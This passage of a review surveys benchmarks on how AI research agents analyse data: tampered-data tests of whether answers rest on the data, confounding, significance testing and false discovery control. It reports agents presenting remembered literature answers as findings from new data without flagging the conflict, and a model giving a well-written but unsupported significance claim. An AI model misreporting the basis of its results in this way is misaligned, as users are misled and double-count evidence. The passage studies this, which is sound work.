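Other questions needed different edits, such as removing a group of patients or some of the cells of one type. Zhang and Li chose the statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every altered file, including the raw counts, to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to hide other signs of tampering. During development, one agent discovered a swap by finding an old file name stored inside a compressed file, so they rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program and removed stored summaries that would have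 revealed the original values.

Each agent worked on every version from a fresh start, without web access. It gave an answer and also stated whether the data supported it. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent meets three conditions:

1. It answers correctly on the original data.
2. When the evidence is gone, it changes its answer or says that the data don't support one.
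3. When the evidence is reversed, it gives the new answer.

All 16 runs on the tendon question chose PECAM1 on the original data, so accuracy was 100%. After the swap, 11 still chose it. Only three runs met all three conditions, which made evidence-grounded accuracy 19%.

The results across all 18 questions, in percent, were:

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
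|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni, Sonnet 5 | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. The agents gave the same answer on the preserved versions as on the original data 98% of the time, and two runs on the original data agreed just as often.

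The multiple-choice format partly explains why agents still chose the original answer after the evidence was withdrawn. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent can still rule out the other three genes and pick the one that is left. Claude said in only 35% of its runs that the remaining data couldn't support an answer, and in most of those it chose the original answer anyway. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. Users who let an agent write a free-form report may therefore see more caution than the main results suggest.

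Haiku's lead is also partly an artifact of the measure. Changing an answer counts as a response to withdrawn evidence even if the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing, so a weaker agent can score higher by guessing again. On a stricter version that requires the agent to say that the evidence is missing, all six agents score between 17% and 28%.

These estimates come from 18 questions in one field, with three runs per agent except Biomni, which had one. The 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. Two of the questions allow a second defensible analysis, although leaving them out changes little. The study is good evidence that agents can be highly accurate while depending only weakly on the data, but 41% isn't a general estimate of how often agents use their data. DiscoveryBench's open-ended questions are much harder to guess, so recall probably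 accounts for fewer of its correct answers.

### What happens when agents can't recognize the genes

An agent might keep the old answer because it can't do the analysis, or because what it already knows outweighs the result. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced each name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the question. The numbers stayed the same. For the Claude agents, the results were:

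| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden, accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could evidently do the analysis. They also nearly always followed reversed evidence, and the GPT agents showed the same pattern. Prior knowledge most likely explains why they had resisted such evidence before, although hiding the names may also have removed other useful cues.

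Hiding the names had less effect when the evidence was withdrawn. Agents still found the original answer about half the time, often by checking three codes and choosing the missing fourth.

Zhang and Li also altered four problems from GeneBench Pro, which are synthetic and so give agents little to remember. The agents' main weakness on these problems was precision. On one, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it estimated −1.87 when the true value was −2.40. Its estimate correctly changed sign with the data, but it got no credit for either answer because both were too far off. On two other problems, agents given scrambled data reported finding no effect but never said that the signal had been removed.

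### When is it reasonable to trust the literature over the data?

A biologist who saw PAX7 marking endothelial cells would probably suspect a mislabelled file. Suppose the literature gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the right marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7, and the new result is 50 times as likely if PAX7 is right, allowing for a possible labelling error. By Bayes' rule, the odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, so keeping the old answer is the rational choice if the question is about biology in general.

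Sonnet 5 reasoned in roughly this way. Zhang and Li had altered the data so that RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, appeared active in the retina's cone cells instead of its rod cells. Sonnet 5 noticed the conflict, concluded that the RHO column looked mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. It was right that something was wrong with the data. Evidence-grounded accuracy still counts the run as a failure, and it is too harsh to the extent that it gives no credit for a warning when an agent keeps the old answer after the evidence is reversed.

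But this defence covers only some of the runs. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, where there is much less reason to suspect an error. Agents did give a weaker signal of doubt through their support ratings. Among the runs that kept the original answer, only 13% included a claim that the data fully supported it. That might alert a user who reads the rating as well as the answer.

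The strength of the defence also depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what is true in general should want the agent to use everything it knows, but someone who has collected new data usually wants to know what those data show, and may already know the literature. If the agent presents the literature's answer as though it came from the new data, the user will count the same evidence twice and become too confident. This is especially harmful when the new data conflict with earlier work, since finding such conflicts is one of the main reasons to collect data.

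An agent can avoid most of this by reporting what it finds in the data separately from what it already knows. In the retina example, it would say that RHO is most active in cones in this file, that this contradicts well-established biology, and that it suspects a labelling error. The user can then check the file. An automatic judge could also reward this kind of report, but it needs explicit instructions. When Zhang and Li gave an Opus 5.5 judge the agent's work and the original answer, a run that followed reversed evidence had only a 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it. When they told the judge that the agent's own analysis had to support a matching answer, the chance rose to 83%.

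## Confounding and the choice of variables to adjust for

An agent that bases its answer on the data can still be wrong, because the groups it compares may differ in more than the factor it is studying. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease and half took a drug. The dataset has three columns: severity on admission, whether the patient took the drug, and whether they recovered.

| | Took the drug | Did not | Difference |
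|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | +5 points |
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | +10 points |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 370 of 500 (74%) | −24 points |

A drug can look harmful overall even if patients with mild cases and patients with severe cases both recover more often with it. This can happen when doctors give the drug mostly to patients with severe cases, who recover less often with or without it. Severity is then a confounder, and statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

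To adjust for severity, the agent can compare patients within each severity group and then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of all patients. This is called standardisation. With $Y$ for recovery, $T$ for treatment and $S$ for severity, it gives

$$\sum_s P(S=s)\,\big[E(Y\mid T=1,S=s)-E(Y\mid T=0,S=s)\big]=0.5\times 5+0.5\times 10=+7.5 \text{ points}$$

Assuming severity is the only confounder, recovery would be 7.5 points higher if everyone took the drug than if nobody did. This is the average effect over all patients. Weighting instead by the patients who took the drug, 80% of whom were severe cases, gives a different estimand, the average effect on the treated, which is 9 points.

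### Why not adjust for everything?

An agent that adjusts for every column it has can get the wrong answer. Suppose that doctors had assigned the drug at random and recorded severity a week later. The table could look the same, but in that case the drug made patients worse, since 400 of the 500 treated patients became severe cases, compared with 100 of the 500 untreated ones. Severity is now a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Comparing patients with the same severity hides this harm, so the crude −24 is the right answer and the adjusted +7.5 is misleading. To distinguish the two situations, the agent has to know whether doctors recorded severity before or after treatment, which the three columns don't show.

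A collider is a variable that two others both influence. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of two unrelated diseases that both put people in hospital. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have disease A and 100 have disease B, including 10 with both. B is equally common among people with and without A, at 10%. Everyone with either disease goes to hospital, along with 110 people who have neither. Among hospital patients, 10% of those with A have B, compared with 45% of those without A. Looking only at hospital patients has created a strong association between two unrelated diseases.

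The collider need not be a column in the dataset, because whoever collected the data may already have selected on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built games around this problem in *CausalGame*. The agent designs drones and sees damage only on those that return. In one game, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes its drones less likely to survive. The best of 30 models reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, so many of the good designs probably came from trial and error.

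### Do models notice the pitfalls without a hint?

Du and colleagues' benchmark, CausalPitfalls, covers 15 such challenges in six categories, including confounding, mediation, and whether a result carries over to another population. They generated five datasets for each challenge from known causal equations, so they know the right answers. Each challenge also has five questions, which give the model progressively less help. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox is whether the paradox is present, and it comes with the name of the confounder and an instruction to adjust for it. The hardest question is only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

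Each model answered once from the raw data and once after writing code and seeing its results. This is less than a full agent, which could keep revising. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Three statistics PhD students graded 150 of them as a check, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Without code | With code | With code, most hints | With code, no hints |
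|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 56.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Code helped the stronger models on some kinds of problems but not all. It raised o4-mini's score on confounding and selection from 41 to 62, but its score on mediation fell from 58 to 50. This may be because running a regression doesn't identify which variables are mediators. Mediation tasks also had one of the highest rates of failed code.

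Removing the hints lowered GPT-4.1's score much more than adding code raised it. The model could evidently do a good part of the analysis when given hints about what to look for, but it often didn't look without them. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rubric for Simpson's paradox gives full credit only if the answer says that the overall association is misleading. A model that reported the right adjusted effect without saying so could lose marks on a question that never mentioned the paradox.

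Names also swayed two of the three models tested. Du and colleagues gave the models data about a drink labelled either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", whose true effect was either good or bad. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its label every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the label but called the drink beneficial every time, so each model was right in two of the four cases. The gene-name experiments suggest that newer agents still have a version of this problem.

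### Identification and estimation

A causal analysis has two parts that can fail separately. Identification is working out whether the data can answer the causal question and, if so, which comparison and adjustments are needed. Estimation is computing the number. In the drug example, deciding that severity is a confounder is identification, and calculating +7.5 is estimation. If identification fails, calling the number an effect overstates what the data show.

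Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, score the two parts separately. They collected 174 questions with real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each one, the agent has to name its research design, estimand, treatment, outcome and control variables, and then provide an estimate with a standard error. Apart from one randomised trial, there are four designs:

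- **Difference-in-differences** compares how outcomes changed over time in a treated and an untreated group (67 questions).
- **Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines treatment (44).
- **Conditional exogeneity** adjusts for measured confounders, as in the drug example (40).
- **Instrumental variables** use something that shifts the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way (22). One study wanted to know how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, and used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random.

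The agent's controls pass if they include every confounder that the reference analysis needs and leave out the mediators, colliders and other variables that would create bias. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 with a Python environment:

| Part of the analysis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 96% |
| Leaves out harmful controls | 94% |
| Type of design | 81% |
| Includes the necessary controls | 76% |
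| Estimand | 75% |
| Whole identification | 38% |
| Estimate falls inside the reference's 95% interval | 83% |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the details of research design are the bottleneck. This is probably right, but the 38% share of fully correct identifications overstates the problem. In 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local" average effect, while the reference calls it a "conditional" one. This is mostly a disagreement about labels, and accepting the model's label would raise the share to at most 54%.

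Another 24 failures come from a single textbook dataset on home visits to young children. The model treated the study as a randomised trial and listed no controls, when it should have adjusted for 25 characteristics of the child and family. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. Without these questions, the model chose the right design 94% of the time. The same questions probably also account for 24 of the 42 cases of missing controls. The remaining 18 still outnumber the 10 cases in which the model included a harmful control. If anything, then, GPT-5.3 seems to adjust for too few variables rather than for every column it has. In one study of gender quotas and health spending, it used no controls, while the reference included five characteristics of each country.

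The results also show that an accurate estimate is weak evidence of a sound identification strategy. On the conditional exogeneity questions, the model chose the right design only 40% of the time, yet its median error was 4%. This can happen when adjustment makes little difference in a dataset, but the same mistake in the drug data would reverse the sign of the estimated effect. However, as with BLADE, some of the answers the benchmark rejects may be defensible.

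### When no adjustment works

Sometimes the data can't settle the question, and *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this. Each generated dataset comes with a story describing which variables influence which. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate and irrigation increases soil erosion, but the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both. The agent has to say which variables it must not adjust for, or report that the effect is not identifiable.

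All 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed much more in what they concluded from it. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data identified an effect when they did not, usually because the story contained an instrument. The subsidy is an instrument because it shifts irrigation without affecting erosion directly. But without further assumptions, an instrument doesn't give the average effect over all farmers, because some would make the same choice about irrigation with or without the subsidy. Even models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

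GPT-6 Astra did best on the discrete judgments, passing 90% of those in the harder of two exams, while the weakest model passed 47%. These tasks are easier than real ones in one important respect, because the agent learns about the unmeasured confounder from the story. With a real dataset, the agent usually has to suspect that a confounder is missing, and the data may contain no sign of it.

### The LaLonde test

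Causal estimates on real data are hard to check because nobody knows the true effect. LaLonde's job-training study helps because it includes an experiment that randomly assigned people to training and estimated that it raised their 1978 earnings by $1,794. Researchers later replaced the experiment's control group with people from two general surveys, PSID and CPS. The survey respondents earned far more than the trainees, so a raw comparison suggests that training reduced earnings by $15,205 with PSID and by $8,498 with CPS. Researchers can test an adjustment method by checking whether it brings these estimates close to $1,794.

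In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) used this test on oci-agent, a system they built at Netflix. A person writes the analysis plan, including the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. The agent then runs a prepared notebook that estimates the effect and checks balance and overlap. Balance means that the treated and untreated groups have similar characteristics, possibly after reweighting. Overlap means that similar people appear in both groups. If overlap is poor, the agent drops people whose estimated probability of treatment is below 10% or above 90%. A second role, the critic, reviews the results and decides whether to certify them.

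Chou and colleagues kept the plan fixed and gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five levels of support:

1. the plan and a small sample of the data, with no way to run code
2. the plan and the full data in the prompt
3. the ability to write and run its own code
4. the same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, a modern method that uses flexible models to adjust for confounders
5. the full oci-agent system

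The $1,794 figure is famous, so a model might reproduce it from memory. Chou and colleagues disguised the data by resampling the rows, renaming the columns and shifting the treated group's earnings to change the true effect. With the data in the prompt, the model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift and were almost never very close to $1,794, so the model wasn't reproducing the figure from memory.

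With the full system, the median error over 20 resampled datasets was 19% with CPS and 52% with PSID. An error of 52% is about $930 on an effect of $1,794. That is imprecise, but when the model wrote its own code, the error wasn't reliably smaller than the effect itself, with or without the instruction about the method. The critic also withheld certification from all but one of the PSID results because overlap was so poor, which may be more useful to a user than the estimate. The $1,794 is itself an experimental estimate from a sample, so some of the remaining error may come from that figure.

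In one of Netflix's own cases, the company wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment makes members more likely to keep subscribing. Sonnet 4.6 on its own ran a defensible regression, and oci-agent's estimate was 25% as large. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to early adopters, who differ from other members in ways the regression had not accounted for. That is plausible, but oci-agent had also dropped the members who were very unlikely to try the new entertainment, so the two estimates describe different groups of people. Without an experiment, nobody knows how much of the gap comes from correcting bias.

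### Does the support supply knowledge or discipline?

The fourth level of support named a suitable method, but on the LaLonde data this wasn't enough. The full system added checks that run every time, a rule for what to do when they fail, and a critic that has to report the result. Most of these additions enforce a procedure rather than supply knowledge. Sonnet 4.6 surely knows what overlap is, but on its own it doesn't reliably check for it and act on the answer. The drop in CausalPitfalls scores when the hints are removed also suggests that models don't reliably apply what they know.

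However, the difference could come from the expert knowledge in the rule about whom to drop, or from the prepared notebook preventing coding mistakes. Giving a model the written rules without the notebook would help to separate these explanations. Also, oci-agent's developers ran the tests themselves, on a model that is no longer among the strongest.

oci-agent mostly makes estimation more disciplined. The plan already listed the confounders, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can choose them. That choice depends on facts about the world and how the data were collected, such as whether severity was recorded before or after treatment. A checklist can prompt the agent to ask about these facts, but the agent has to get them from another source.

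Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, let agents make part of this choice. Medical language models proposed confounders in data on heart patients, and experts reviewed their suggestions. After three rounds, the 95% confidence intervals for one treatment had shrunk from 0.260 to 0.133. A narrow interval shows only that an estimate is stable, though Lee and colleagues treat the change as a sign of less bias. With ten times as many patients, the crude estimate in the drug example would still be around −24, which has the wrong sign, but its interval would be much narrower.

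### Unequal tuning in machine-learning experiments

Confounding also affects experiments that an agent runs itself. Suppose an agent invents a new training method, tries 50 settings for it, and compares the best result with a standard method on default settings. The new method scores 82 and the standard one 80. If the standard method would have reached 82.5 with the same tuning, the new method is slightly worse. Tuning confounds the comparison because it affects the score and was done mainly for the new method, just as the drug was given mainly to severe cases. Giving one method more computing time can mislead in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard method as an experimental control and recommends tuning it with comparable care.

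Whether a comparison is fair depends on the question. If the new method needs twice the computing time by design, the extra time is more like a mediator than a confounder. Giving both methods equal time shows which performs better for the same computing time, while letting each run to completion shows which gets the higher score. Either can be a sensible estimand, but the agent has to report which one it chose.

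Researchers who evaluate agents do control for confounders such as hardware, tools and tuning. *MARS* (2026) notes that the leading agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, ran on different hardware with different time limits, and reruns some of them on the same type of machine. *FML-bench* (2026) gives six research agents the same code editor and experiment runner so that differences in their results reflect their strategies. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) checked whether agents had improved on 20 published baselines merely by tuning them. Ten of the baselines were already tuned, and when the agent was allowed only to tune, with the same model, hardware and time, it achieved a small fraction of its usual gain. On one benchmark of Mars images, the gain fell from 46.4 to 4.3. In the unrestricted run on that benchmark, the agent had replaced the underlying network, so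 the gain was real, but it wouldn't be evidence that any other change made at the same time had helped.

In all of these cases, people noticed the problem and designed the controls. There seems to be no direct test of whether agents notice it in their own experiments. This is a concern partly because how much an agent tunes depends heavily on its instructions. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, a 2026 study, found that AIDE, a widely used research agent, tuned too little by default and that explicit guidance on tuning raised its scores in 7 of 9 competitions. An agent told to improve a new method could easily tune that method and leave the baseline untuned.

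*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It gave agents a failing production system, such as a greenhouse, with about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a fix. An agent was counted as having tested a relevant control only if it changed that control on its own, since otherwise it couldn't attribute the result. GPT-6 Astra did this in 94% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 59%, while most open-weight models did it in fewer than half. The best current agents can therefore isolate a single change when looking for a cause, but this doesn't show that they would do so when comparing their own method with a baseline, where the unequal treatment may be spread over hours of earlier work. A direct test would give an agent a log in which one method had 50 tuning runs and the other had none, ask which method is better, and check whether the agent requests more runs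 before answering.

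## Significance tests, one at a time and many at once

After setting up a fair comparison, an agent must still work out whether the difference it sees could be due to chance. For a single question, this means choosing a suitable significance test and running it correctly. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this and trained a small model to do it better.

One of their examples tests whether tumour samples with more mutations also contain a higher share of cancer cells. A few extreme samples dominate the data. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still fitted a linear regression and reported a highly significant association. The association is not significant under Spearman's test, which gives extreme values less weight because it uses only the rank order of the values. GPT-5.4's code ran without errors and its report read well, so a user could easily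 have missed the problem.

### One hypothesis, one p-value

The benchmark P-Bench has 425 tasks from economics papers, cancer-genomics papers and biostatistics teaching materials. The agent gets a hypothesis, a dataset and a description of the columns, and must choose the method itself. It works in R, a statistical programming language, and returns a method, a p-value and a decision at the 0.05 threshold. One task is to test whether therapy by phone reduced depression among older people in India who live alone. The reference analysis is a regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, and it gives p = 0.876.

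To get the reference answers, Miao and colleagues reran each published analysis on a clean machine and took the p-value from the log, not from the paper. For the biology papers, they rebuilt the analysis from the methods section. They dropped any claim that the rerun did not match, and reviewers trained in statistics checked every remaining task. This makes the reference numbers reproducible, but a different test could still be defensible.

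An agent gets the conclusion right if it rejects the null hypothesis when the reference does, and not otherwise. A stricter score also requires a similar p-value. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert each one to a z-score,

$$z(p)=\Phi^{-1}(1-p/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and allow a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.04, the agent passes with anything from about 0.011 to 0.05. The 222 hard tasks either need a method that takes careful set-up or contain planted data problems such as outliers. These are the average scores for a single attempt, in percent:

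| Model | Easy: conclusion | Easy: p-value too | Hard: conclusion | Hard: p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the same model after training) | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

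Random guessing would get half of the conclusions right, so GPT-5.4's 58% on the hard tasks is a poor score. Some models score below 50% because a run without a readable answer counts as wrong. Miao and colleagues also report how often at least one of three attempts reached the right conclusion, but three random guesses would include a correct one 87.5% of the time.

The stricter score probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. It counts a p-value of $10^{-8}$ as wrong when the reference is $10^{-10}$, although readers would draw the same conclusion from both. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other strong models released since the spring.

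### What training changed

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 from an open-weight coding model at two sizes, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They built 8,642 synthetic tasks, in which a program generates the data, runs the standard method on it and records the p-value. In one task, the question is whether two groups of servers respond at different speeds. The response times are heavily skewed, so the reference method is a rank-based test, which gives p = 0.018. An ordinary t-test, which compares the averages, gives p = 0.07 and leads to the opposite conclusion.

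The model first learned to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which reached the right decision. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted each task several times and training favoured the attempts with the highest reward. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on how close the p-value was to the reference, and the rest on the conclusion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter score on easy tasks was 36% before training, 30% after imitation alone, 44% after reinforcement learning alone and 66% after both.

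Miao and colleagues looked more closely at one attempt per task by the 7-billion model, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the stricter score | 124 | 212 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| Wrong choice of method | 50 | 29 |

Before training, the most common failure was a run breaking down, and most of the improvement came from fixing this. Training also clearly improved the statistical work. For example, passes on tasks that needed Spearman's test rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. Of the 213 failures that remained, 78 involved the wrong model or design and 65 involved mishandled data problems. None was simply a miscalculation made after the data and model had been chosen. There is no similar count of failures by type for GPT-5.4, whose errors may be distributed differently.

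The trained 14-billion-parameter model roughly matches GPT-5.4 overall, which is impressive for its size. It does better on hard conclusions and worse on easy ones, though the difference in the stricter score on hard tasks is small. The result suggests that much of agents' poor testing comes from habits that training can change. However, the model was rewarded for matching reference p-values, which gives it an advantage on a benchmark that scores the same thing.

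### How false positives add up

P-Bench gives the agent one hypothesis at a time, but an agent exploring a dataset can test hundreds. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and every null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64.$$

With 100 tests, it is more than 99%. Choosing the best of many training runs creates a similar problem in machine learning.

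Suppose an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses and 5% of them are true. Each test has 80% power, which means it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists.

- Of the 100 true hypotheses, the agent finds 80.
- Of the 1,900 false ones, 5% come out significant anyway, which gives 95 false findings.

More than half of the 175 findings are therefore false, even though every test has the intended 5% false-positive rate. The expected share of false findings among all findings is called the false discovery rate, and it depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If half of the 2,000 had been true, the agent would have made 800 true findings and 50 false ones, a rate of about 6%. Agents can generate hypotheses with little effort, so many of those hypotheses probably have a low chance of being true.

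### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.005 instead of 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 10 × 0.005 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the stricter threshold greatly reduces power. With 2,000 tests, the threshold would be 0.000025.

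The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, so it tolerates a few false findings among many true ones. To keep the rate at 5% over $m$ tests, the agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05\,k/m$. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and declares that one and all the smaller ones significant. For ten tests, this might look as follows:

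| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05? | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | yes | significant | 0.005 | significant |
| 2 | 0.008 | yes | no | 0.010 | significant |
| 3 | 0.017 | yes | no | 0.015 | significant |
| 4 | 0.019 | yes | no | 0.020 | significant |
| 5 | 0.041 | yes | no | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.048 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
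| 7–10 | 0.12 to 0.90 | no | no | 0.035 to 0.050 | no |

Without a correction, the agent would report six findings. Bonferroni leaves one and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third result, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth p-value is within its limit. The procedure's usual guarantee on the false discovery rate requires tests that are independent or positively related, which an agent can't always ensure.

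### The number of tests isn't known in advance

Both corrections need the total number of tests, which an agent usually doesn't know. Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that an agent's hypotheses arrive one at a time, that the agent has to act on each result immediately, and that some experiments fail partway.

Suppose the agent in the table reports its four findings and then runs an eleventh test, which gives p = 0.7. The limits are now multiples of 0.05/11. The fourth p-value, 0.019, exceeds its new limit of 0.018, and the third still exceeds its own, so only two findings remain significant. The agent may already have built on the other two. Stopping early also causes trouble, because an agent that keeps testing until something looks significant will eventually get such a result by chance. The agent needs a measure of evidence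 that stays valid whenever it stops.

### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from data, and its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null. If the null is true, the bets don't make money on average, so a large sum is evidence against the null.

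An agent can use e-values to gather evidence on one hypothesis from several tests:

1. It runs a test and gets a p-value $p$.
2. It converts this to an e-value with the formula $e=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. With $\kappa=1/2$, this is $1/(2\sqrt p)$, so a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5.
3. It multiplies the new e-value by the earlier ones to get a running total $E$.
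4. It rejects the null hypothesis if $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate it is willing to accept. Otherwise, it runs another test or gives up.

This works because each new e-value averages at most 1 under the null, whatever happened before. Multiplying by it can't raise the running product $E$ on average, so $E$ averages at most 1 no matter when the agent stops. Since $E$ is also non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

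Multiplying p-values doesn't give a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, which looks significant but isn't. Fisher's combined test corrects for this, but only when the tests are independent and their number doesn't depend on the results. The disadvantage of e-values is that they require stronger evidence. With $\kappa=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to be significant on its own.

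### POPPER: testing what a hypothesis implies

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, an agent system built around this method. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists test a theory by trying to refute its consequences. POPPER takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), and looks for narrower claims it can test with the available data.

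In each round, a design agent proposes one such test. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on its result. Another language model, the relevance checker, rejects tests that have too little to do with the main hypothesis. An execution agent then writes the code and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value. The rounds continue until the combined e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ or the system runs out of attempts.

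For ZAP70, the rounds went like this:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change pathway activity? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

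The third test gave no p-value. The published final total makes sense only if POPPER treated the missing result as a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence. With $\alpha=0.1$, the total had to reach 10 for POPPER to accept the hypothesis, and it did so after the fourth test.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and on two sets of 20 gene hypotheses, one about interleukin-2 and the other about interferon-gamma, another immune signal. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no hypothesis should hold. All the systems here used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the target false-positive rate was 10%. Each cell gives the false-positive rate followed by the power, in percent:

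| System | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10 / 64 | 8 / 58 | 9 / 59 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13 / 61 | 34 / 90 | 30 / 72 |
| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31 / 74 | 26 / 80 | 17 / 65 |
| ReAct agent | 8 / 38 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Self-Refine agent (revises after criticism) | 12 / 48 | 10 / 18 | 7 / 7 |

POPPER kept its false-positive rate close to the target and found far more true effects than the ordinary agents. The ReAct agent made no false claims about the genes, but only because it almost never accepted a hypothesis.

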